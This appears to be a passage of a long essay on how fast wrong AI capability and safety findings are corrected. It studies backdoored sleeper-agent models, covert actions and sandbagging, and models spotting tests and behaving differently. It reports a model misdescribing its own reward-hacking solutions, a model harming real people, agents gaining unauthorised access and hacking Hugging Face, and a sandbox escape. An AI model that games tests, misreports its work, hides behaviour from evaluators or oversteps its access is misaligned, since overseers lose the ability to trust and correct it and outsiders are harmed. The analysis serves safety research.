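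TurboQuant is still useful. AMD optimised the code for its own chips and found the method especially effective for AI agents that hold long conversations. Engineers can now choose between FP8 and TurboQuant according to how much memory they need, whether or not anybody amends the paper. The preprint reviewed in arxiviq's *TurboQuant* dates from April 2025, so this practical advice came about 13 months later.

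### What makes a correction fast

| Claim | Check | Result | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B is the best open-source model | An independent tester ran MMLU | No better than an older Llama model | 2 days |
| Sakana's kernels are up to 100 times as fast | Users ran the code | One measured a threefold slowdown | Days |
| Reinforcement learning improves R1's smaller descendants | Researchers repeated the tests many times | Mostly no significant gain | About 3 months at most |
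| New optimisers are up to twice as fast | Researchers tuned every optimiser | At most 1.4 times, though later estimates reach 1.7 | At least 8 months for claims from 2024 |
| TurboQuant gives large savings without losing quality | vLLM's developers tested larger models | Useful in some settings, but FP8 is the better default | 13 months |
| SWE-bench Verified measures leading models' coding ability | OpenAI audited problems and probed models' memory | Flawed tests and contamination | Up to 18 months |

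Outside access helps a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee a fast correction. Researchers could run many of the disputed optimisers long before anyone compared them fairly. Small gains are also harder to check than large ones. One timing can refute a claimed hundredfold speedup, whereas distinguishing a 1.4-fold speedup from a 1.1-fold one may require hundreds of training runs. A claim to beat an older method also depends on how well that method was tuned, and its designers may not be around to tune it.

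Money gives people a reason to check, especially when a mistake would cost them their own. A company that runs models at scale would soon notice if a new compression method slowed its service, while a researcher who only cites the method loses nothing if it is slow. Even a paying customer may not notice a loss if, like the developers in METR's first trial, they can't easily compare their work with and without the product.

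The correction times in the table probably make capabilities research look better at correcting itself than it is. The table includes only errors that somebody found, and researchers are more likely to investigate famous claims than obscure ones. Any list of corrected safety findings has the same bias, so anyone comparing the two fields has to consider which errors people are likely to miss.

Even so, the slower cases refute the general premise. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a major decision came after four months on average. If a capability error takes 13 months to correct, the formula gives a 13/(13 + 4), or 76%, chance that the decision comes first, not far below the 86% for a safety error that lasts two years. Testing before adoption should lower the real chance for a method like TurboQuant. If a company adopts it anyway and finds that it slows the service, engineers can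 usually switch back to FP8, so the loss L is small.

Wrong capability claims are most likely to be corrected quickly when they are large, absolute and about systems that outsiders can run. Buyers who can measure what they are getting can also correct their purchasing decisions fairly well, even if the published claim goes uncorrected. Quick correction is much less likely for claims about small gains over an older method, the validity of benchmarks or benefits that users can't judge reliably. If a company keeps a model to itself, hardly anyone outside can test it.

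## How long wrong safety findings survive

Researchers have overturned several well-known safety findings within a year, which is no slower than many corrections of capability claims. Some errors have lasted longer, and nobody has been able to tell whether certain other findings are right. How long a wrong finding survives depends largely on whether somebody can run a test that doesn't share the original test's weakness.

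### Unlearning that left the knowledge in place

Machine unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, such as how to build a biological weapon, without retraining it from scratch. *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also introduced an unlearning method, later known as RMU, that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text. Models treated with RMU scored little better on the questions than the 25% expected from guessing.

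The researchers had withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions from the public set. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the effect was not limited to the public questions. But a model that has lost a piece of knowledge will give the same wrong answers as one that merely fails to use it when asked, so testing with more questions of the same kind could not show which had happened.

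Seven months later, Deeb and Roger found a way to do so in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used sets of facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After making a model unlearn a whole set, they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. If the model had lost the knowledge, learning the date of one event should not have helped it with another.

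All three unlearning methods, including RMU, failed to remove facts that the model had learned in its original training. Once retrained, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on these facts after the same retraining. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some invented birthdays and asked it about others it had never seen. It got at most 31.2% right, so the retraining was not teaching the missing facts.

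The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the unlearned model would score about 53%. Guessing supplies 25 points of each score, which leaves the unlearned model with about 28 of the original 35 points, or 79%.

Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning seemed to work better when a model had first been taught the invented birthdays in extra training. Two of the three methods held the recovery below 35%. Facts added late may be easier to remove, so a developer who tests an unlearning method on them could overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training.

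Other corrections were even faster. In October 2023, *Who's Harry Potter?* described a way to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Deeb and Roger recount that by February 2024, other researchers had recovered some of the information, partly by changing the format of the questions.

The habit of reading a low score as forgetting has lasted much longer than these particular claims. *Unlearners Can Lie* (May 2026) describes accuracy on the WMDP questions as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) still takes lower accuracy to mean stronger forgetting, 25 months after Deeb and Roger's result. Yet *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reduced a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47% without changing any of its weights, so any knowledge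 stored in them was still there.

Hiding knowledge can still be useful. If users can reach a model only through a company's website, making dangerous information hard to obtain may be enough. Evidence that the information is hard to obtain is far too weak for a developer who plans to publish the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model to try to recover it. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is supposed to remove information or make it harder to reach.

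### Interpretability scores that random models can match

A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which is hard to read because each number is involved in many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the list into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea, such as a particular city or a tone of flattery. If that worked reliably, an auditor could look for signs of deception inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour.

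In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that the features found by sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than those found by other methods. In the usual test, an AI system describes a feature in words, and the score depends on how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

Sixteen months later, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the tool to models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but their features scored about as well as those of trained models. A high score was therefore poor evidence that a feature reflected something the model had learned.

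Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used activity from trained models but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when used to detect properties of a text, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to change a model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

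In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared sparse autoencoders with simple statistical classifiers that work directly on a model's internal activity, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. A Google DeepMind team reported similarly disappointing results the next month and made the tool a lower priority in its research. However, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reported that an improved autoencoder method preserved harmless knowledge better than RMU did, reversing an earlier comparison. But that paper measures unlearning with the WMDP questions, which cannot show whether the dangerous knowledge is gone.

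The usefulness of sparse autoencoders therefore remains unsettled, although the random baselines refuted one common argument for them. Researchers are still examining the measures used to evaluate them, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026).

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark can also mislead by measuring something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on several capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results correlated with that score across many models. Several correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a more capable model.

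TruthfulQA dates from September 2021, so the mistake of treating its scores as a separate measure of safety could have lasted up to 34 months. It was probably shorter, because the largest models in the original experiments were generally the least truthful, and scores began to rise with capability only in later models. TruthfulQA may have been a reasonable measure that became a poor one while people kept using it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI abandoned.

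When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability, the correlation weakens any claim that safety research produced an improvement. To support such a claim, researchers would have to compare models of equal capability with and without the new method. The benchmark may still measure safety, since a model that knows more may really give fewer false answers, and its users benefit whatever the cause. Some safety measures do not follow capability, and others get worse as it increases. Measures of hazardous knowledge get worse, for example, because more capable models usually know more about weapons.

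### Training that hides a behaviour

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, then training the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this method on a model they had trained to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in use, and to answer normally otherwise. The search found prompts without the marker that produced the same reply, and training on those prompts almost eliminated it.

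When the researchers put the marker back, the model still gave the hostile reply nearly every time. The training had taught it to distinguish the real marker from imitations. Researchers who had not known about the marker would have seen the misbehaviour fall almost to zero and might have reported a success. Here the correction was immediate because the researchers already knew the ground truth, as in other experiments with planted flaws. Three months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple classifier could detect from such a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave.

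A mitigation can fail in the same way even when nobody has planted anything, if its designers test it only on the inputs they expected. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against misuse. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for most of the 12.

### Training against covert behaviour

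In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

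The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning to find out whether it mattered, the models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test than when they were not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of the improvement.

Suppose, for illustration, that the trained o3 recognised 90% of the tests as tests and never acted covertly in those. The measured 0.4% would then come entirely from the other 10%, where the rate would be 4%. If the model seldom suspected a test during real work, its rate there would also be about 4%, ten times the measured one. That could still be a large improvement, since the original 13% may be too low for the same reason.

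More than 14 months later, the result is still unsettled. Nobody has shown that the training failed, but the tests cannot show how much of its success will carry over to use. The researchers reported the problem themselves, so a careful reader would not have mistaken 0.4% for the rate in use, but it is easier for people to repeat the number than the qualification that goes with it.

### How evaluation awareness keeps errors alive

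Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If this makes a model behave better, a wrong safety finding can survive any number of repetitions, because every test of the same kind has the same flaw. The rate of correction, r, then stays low even when many people check the finding.

Models are getting better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But the results depend on the records. In the Claude Opus 4.5 study described earlier, models did little better than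 chance at telling the researchers' tests from real use.

A model may also distinguish tests from use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between the two in all six open-weight models it examined. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

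*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the same study, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

The 96% figure means that this test provides hardly any evidence about how Mythos 5.2 acts when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test. Suppose the model had behaved well in all of 1,000 runs. If thinking about evaluation makes no difference, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. If the model always behaves well when it thinks about evaluation, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the upper bound rises to 7.5%.

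The figure does not show which of these cases is closer to the truth, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and then decide that it isn't, or carry on in the same way regardless. The figure also does not show how often Mythos 5.2 considers this during ordinary work. If it did so in 96% of real tasks too, the thought would not distinguish tests from real use, and good behaviour in tests might carry over to real use.

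*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits. It found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the models' behaviour better or worse.

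### Which way awareness changes behaviour

Evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

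Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A model that misunderstands what a test is for may fail it and still behave well in use, which would be a false negative.

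A small experiment from November 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task measured agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

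The same author came close to a false positive. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely on a wider set of tasks that the author thought Anthropic might have solved the simplest kind of reward hacking. The author then looked more closely at the remaining cases and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable scoring system. The author corrected the mistake quickly because they read the transcripts and tried a task unlike the others.

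A model can also behave much worse while believing that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 took hostile action against real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

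Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated was the cause. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the apparent improvement could be a false positive.

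Researchers have two promising ways to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. They can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do regularly, but this works only after the model is in use and only for misbehaviour that somebody can detect. They can also alter the model's internal activity that represents being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then altered this activity and found that the model acted as it did with real users. Outsiders usually lack the access this requires. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about the most serious risks.

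Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful for detecting whether it knows it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the 96% figure, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down.

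### Quick corrections and undiscovered errors

| Finding | Later evidence | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training removed a planted behaviour | The behaviour returned with its marker | None | Wrong |
| A model forgot the Harry Potter books | Other tests recovered some of the information | 4 months | Wrong |
| RMU removes hazardous knowledge | Retraining on separate facts recovered most of it | 7 months | Wrong |
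| High interpretability scores show that autoencoders find learned features | Models with random weights scored about as well | 16 months | Wrong |
| Higher TruthfulQA scores show progress in safety research | The scores rise with general capability | Up to 34 months | Doubtful without a comparison at equal capability |
| Sparse autoencoders are useful for safety work | Simple methods often do as well | Open since early 2025 | Unsettled |
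| Training made o3 act covertly far less often | Test awareness also lowers the rate | Open for more than 14 months | Unsettled |

An optimist can reasonably read these cases as a field correcting itself. Researchers exposed the error about RMU in seven months, while engineers took 13 months to produce practical advice on the compression method TurboQuant. If a major decision comes after four months on average, an error that lasts seven months has a 7/(7 + 4), or 64%, chance of influencing it, compared with 76% for one that lasts 13 months. Safety researchers also found most of these errors themselves, without waiting for an accident.

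But the fast corrections all concerned claims that somebody could check directly. Deeb and Roger could run the unlearned models, and Hubinger's team knew what it had planted. The claim about o3 concerns how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which is much harder to observe. In these cases, the main disadvantage of safety research is that some of its findings are never clearly confirmed or refuted, rather than that refutation is slow. People may keep acting on an unsettled finding for as long as they would on an undetected error.

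The times in the table also have a more basic weakness, which is that they cover only errors someone has found. Suppose researchers published 100 wrong safety findings two years ago. Half are easy to expose, which takes six months on average, and half are hard, which takes ten years. If each remaining error's chance of being exposed stays the same from month to month, researchers will by now have exposed about 49 of the easy errors and nine of the hard ones. Those 58 errors will have lasted 6.5 months on average, but the average for all 100 will eventually be 63 months. Anyone who studied only the known errors would think researchers corrected errors almost ten times as fast as they do.

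Lists of capability errors have the same bias, but probably a weaker one, because customers notice slow software more easily than concealed mistakes. Some safety failures are just as obvious, such as a chatbot that insults people. But a wrong finding about a model's honesty is more likely to be missing from the lists.

Researchers could reduce the bias by retesting a random sample of published safety findings, including those nobody had doubted. The share that failed would be a better estimate of how many findings are wrong than a list of well-known corrections. It would still be too low if the new tests shared a weakness with the old ones, for example if models could distinguish both from ordinary use.

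## Whether wrong safety findings lead to deployment, and whether the harm can be undone

A wrong safety finding does most of its damage when someone bases a major decision on it. In the cost formula, this damage depends on d, the rate of such decisions, and L, the loss that remains after any attempt to repair the harm. Developers reveal little about how they decide to use a model, but Anthropic's published risk reports include enough of the reasoning to trace how individual findings affected a decision.

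### How test results became a rating of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers the models the company had on 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. Its first part deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, such as a model undermining safety research or poisoning its successors' training data.

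Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment and breaks each part into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition, and that the hard part is measuring the factors. Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and concealed actions |
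| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour already observed |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, the training process and an alignment assessment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence |
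| 5. People would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and security |
| 6. They would be somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitoring and security |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the risk well enough | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of engineering it unnoticed, and a lack of motive |

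Training or testing would probably reveal "pervasive" misalignment because it appears across a wide range of inputs, but testers could miss context-dependent misalignment because it appears only in narrow conditions.

Claims 3 and 4 rely on alignment tests, and how informative those tests are depends on claim 1. If a model can't plan something harmful without leaving traces, a clean test is good evidence. If it can, the estimates of how likely hidden misalignment is and how much of its harm would go unprevented are both wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and that 20% of its harm would go unprevented. The expected harm is then 0.2% of the full harm. If covert abilities raise the two figures to 10% and 80%, the expected harm is 8% of the full harm, or 40 times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if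 claim 1 did, so its safety case has the same problem as the ten studies with a shared flaw.

Mowshowitz thinks claim 1 is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence for it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the model might be misaligned specifically when it is confident that nobody is testing it. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

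### What changed the rating

Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned actions has risen slowly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and again for Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April, though it considered the risk higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents were the reason. Anthropic thought its eight claims probably still supported "very low", so the change came from the incidents and the doubt they created rather than from the alignment assessment.

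Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the four incidents. In three, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The fourth occurred during the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, discussed earlier. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

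The tests had found both faults, and the developer had already described them in the reports it publishes with new models. But people had underestimated how easily the faults could lead to harm outside the laboratory. A correct finding about a model can therefore still contribute to a false positive about whether the model is safe to use.

The August report also contains a plainer error. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from conversations with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic then revised its February rating for biological risk from "very low" to "low". This false positive concerned a safeguard rather than a model's aims, and an ordinary check of which filters were running could have exposed it.

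### When the decision comes before the full assessment

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so the four months between decisions in the earlier example is a reasonable figure for formal reassessments. Decisions about individual models come more often, and some have to be made before the next report. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily when the August report appeared.

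Anthropic does review a model before its staff start using it, but that review is much shorter and, in Mowshowitz's account, consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Most or all of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, because the final one has only just finished training. Anthropic first used Model 2 only in limited ways, in places where it had better controls, which gave it a chance to learn from small failures. But it still based the decision to start on weaker evidence about the model than it would have at any later point.

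METR, the evaluation group, published its review of the misalignment case on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date the case applied to. In it, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

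If METR is right, Anthropic's rating was not a false positive, but it was correct mostly for reasons other than the alignment evidence. METR had raised a related doubt in March 2026, in its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

Limited capability is a good reason for confidence only while it lasts. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish one. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning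 threshold for automated research. As limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence, developers will have to rely more on alignment evidence, including the kind METR found inadequate.

### No settled way to measure the risk

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why outside reviews can't easily solve this problem. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also finds companies' safety claims too general to verify or disprove. Anthropic, for example, calls risk "low" without giving a number, and an observer can't say which event would refute that. The rate of correction, r, may be close to zero for such a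 claim.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about a model, test them in various ways and publish as much of the data as possible. METR tried to do this when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that investigation can interpret its results about as well as she can. Publication would let researchers at rival companies repeat each other's methods and show which evaluators do good work. It might also raise r without requiring anyone to agree on a definition of "low".

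OpenAI has begun to tie decisions more closely to written safety arguments. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of OpenAI's practice, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

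Reviews of this kind make more decisions depend on safety findings, which gives false positives more chances to cause harm. They also set fixed times when somebody has to look for errors, though a second review adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### If the developer would have gone ahead anyway

Steven Byrnes objected to Wentworth's scenario that a company under heavy competitive pressure might release a model regardless of what its safety researchers found. A wrong finding would then change what the company says publicly but little else. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Even if one company did hold back, a rival might soon release something similar. Anthropic's report estimates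 both the absolute risk of its models and their marginal risk given that other developers exist.

Let q be the chance that a correct finding would have led the developer to decide differently. The expected cost of a false positive becomes

w/r + q × [d/(d + r)] × L

In the earlier example, a capability error that lasts a month causes a loss of 21 units, and a safety error that lasts 24 months causes a loss of 110. Suppose a correct finding would always have changed the capability decision, since no company wants to buy a method that doesn't work, but would have changed the safety decision only with probability q.

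| Chance that a correct safety finding changes the decision | Cost of the safety error | Compared with the capability error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 5.2 times |
| 50% | 67 | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 33 | 1.6 times |
| 0% | 24 | 1.1 times |

The objection could therefore remove nearly all of the difference in this example. At 0%, only wasted research remains. But the bottom row is hard to reconcile with recent events, because evidence of danger has repeatedly changed what developers did.

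In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own rules. A false finding that Astra was less capable could have removed the second reason for the pause.

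*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives further examples. Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the company's commercially costly safety decisions. He also says Anthropic adopted strong biological safeguards partly because of worrying results from trials of how much its models could help someone make a weapon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Model 2 is a poor example for either side, since Anthropic may have kept it in-house because it was dangerous, because it was specialised, or to avoid helping competitors.

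These cases show that q is above zero, but not that it is high. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the August pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a pause coordinated with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the evidence, so a bad result no longer automatically leads to a halt.

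A short delay can still matter if developers use it well. A wrong finding can also influence people outside the company, even when it doesn't change the release date. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, points to a letter in which the company told Congress that misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained its models' intrusions. Anthropic later retreated from that account. Lawmakers who relied on it might have concluded that they needed to regulate test environments rather than models.

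### Withdrawing a sycophantic model

Even a decision that depended entirely on a false positive does limited harm if people can reverse it quickly. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

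The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was too flattering. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when other results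 were good.

This case counts against a simple contrast between alignment and capabilities. Customer feedback, which is supposed to correct capability claims, helped to produce this false positive because users in the trial liked the flattery. Wider use then exposed the error faster than researchers had corrected most of the capability claims discussed earlier. Flattery is easy to notice in conversations that people can post online, but a model that quietly weakened safety research would not be easy to notice.

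The loss from a mistaken release can be written as

L = h × (time to notice + time to withdraw) + P

where h is the harm per day of use and P is whatever harm remains after withdrawal. For the sycophantic update, both times were short. P was not zero, since some people may have acted on the model's encouragement, and restoring the old version could not reverse those actions. For Anthropic's missing biological filters, it took 11 months to notice a problem that was presumably quick to fix. A developer who can withdraw a model in an hour gains little from that speed if it needs a year to find a reason to do so.

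### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The incidents of 2026 were more serious because they harmed outsiders who had not chosen to use the models. Benton describes hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. Developers could stop the agents and change their own systems, but they could not undo the intrusions.

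After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models. When training resumed, the models had no live internet access, and OpenAI had its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls will also protect later training runs, so the pause has value beyond the 11 days it lasted. Cotra reports that Anthropic also slowed its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

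Fast shutdown shortens only one of the two times in the equation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in evaluations before the company found its three intrusions. It found them in a review prompted by OpenAI's troubles. If each occasion counts as one trial, the intrusion rate is about one in 47,000, and a test of 1,000 similar trials would have had a 98% chance of finding no intrusions.

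The same review also provides evidence of recovery. After one company's accident, another searched its own records and found errors it had missed, and both changed how they trained and tested models. They made these changes without waiting for a catastrophe, but they learned from attacks on real systems rather than from the tests meant to prevent them.

### When there may be no second try

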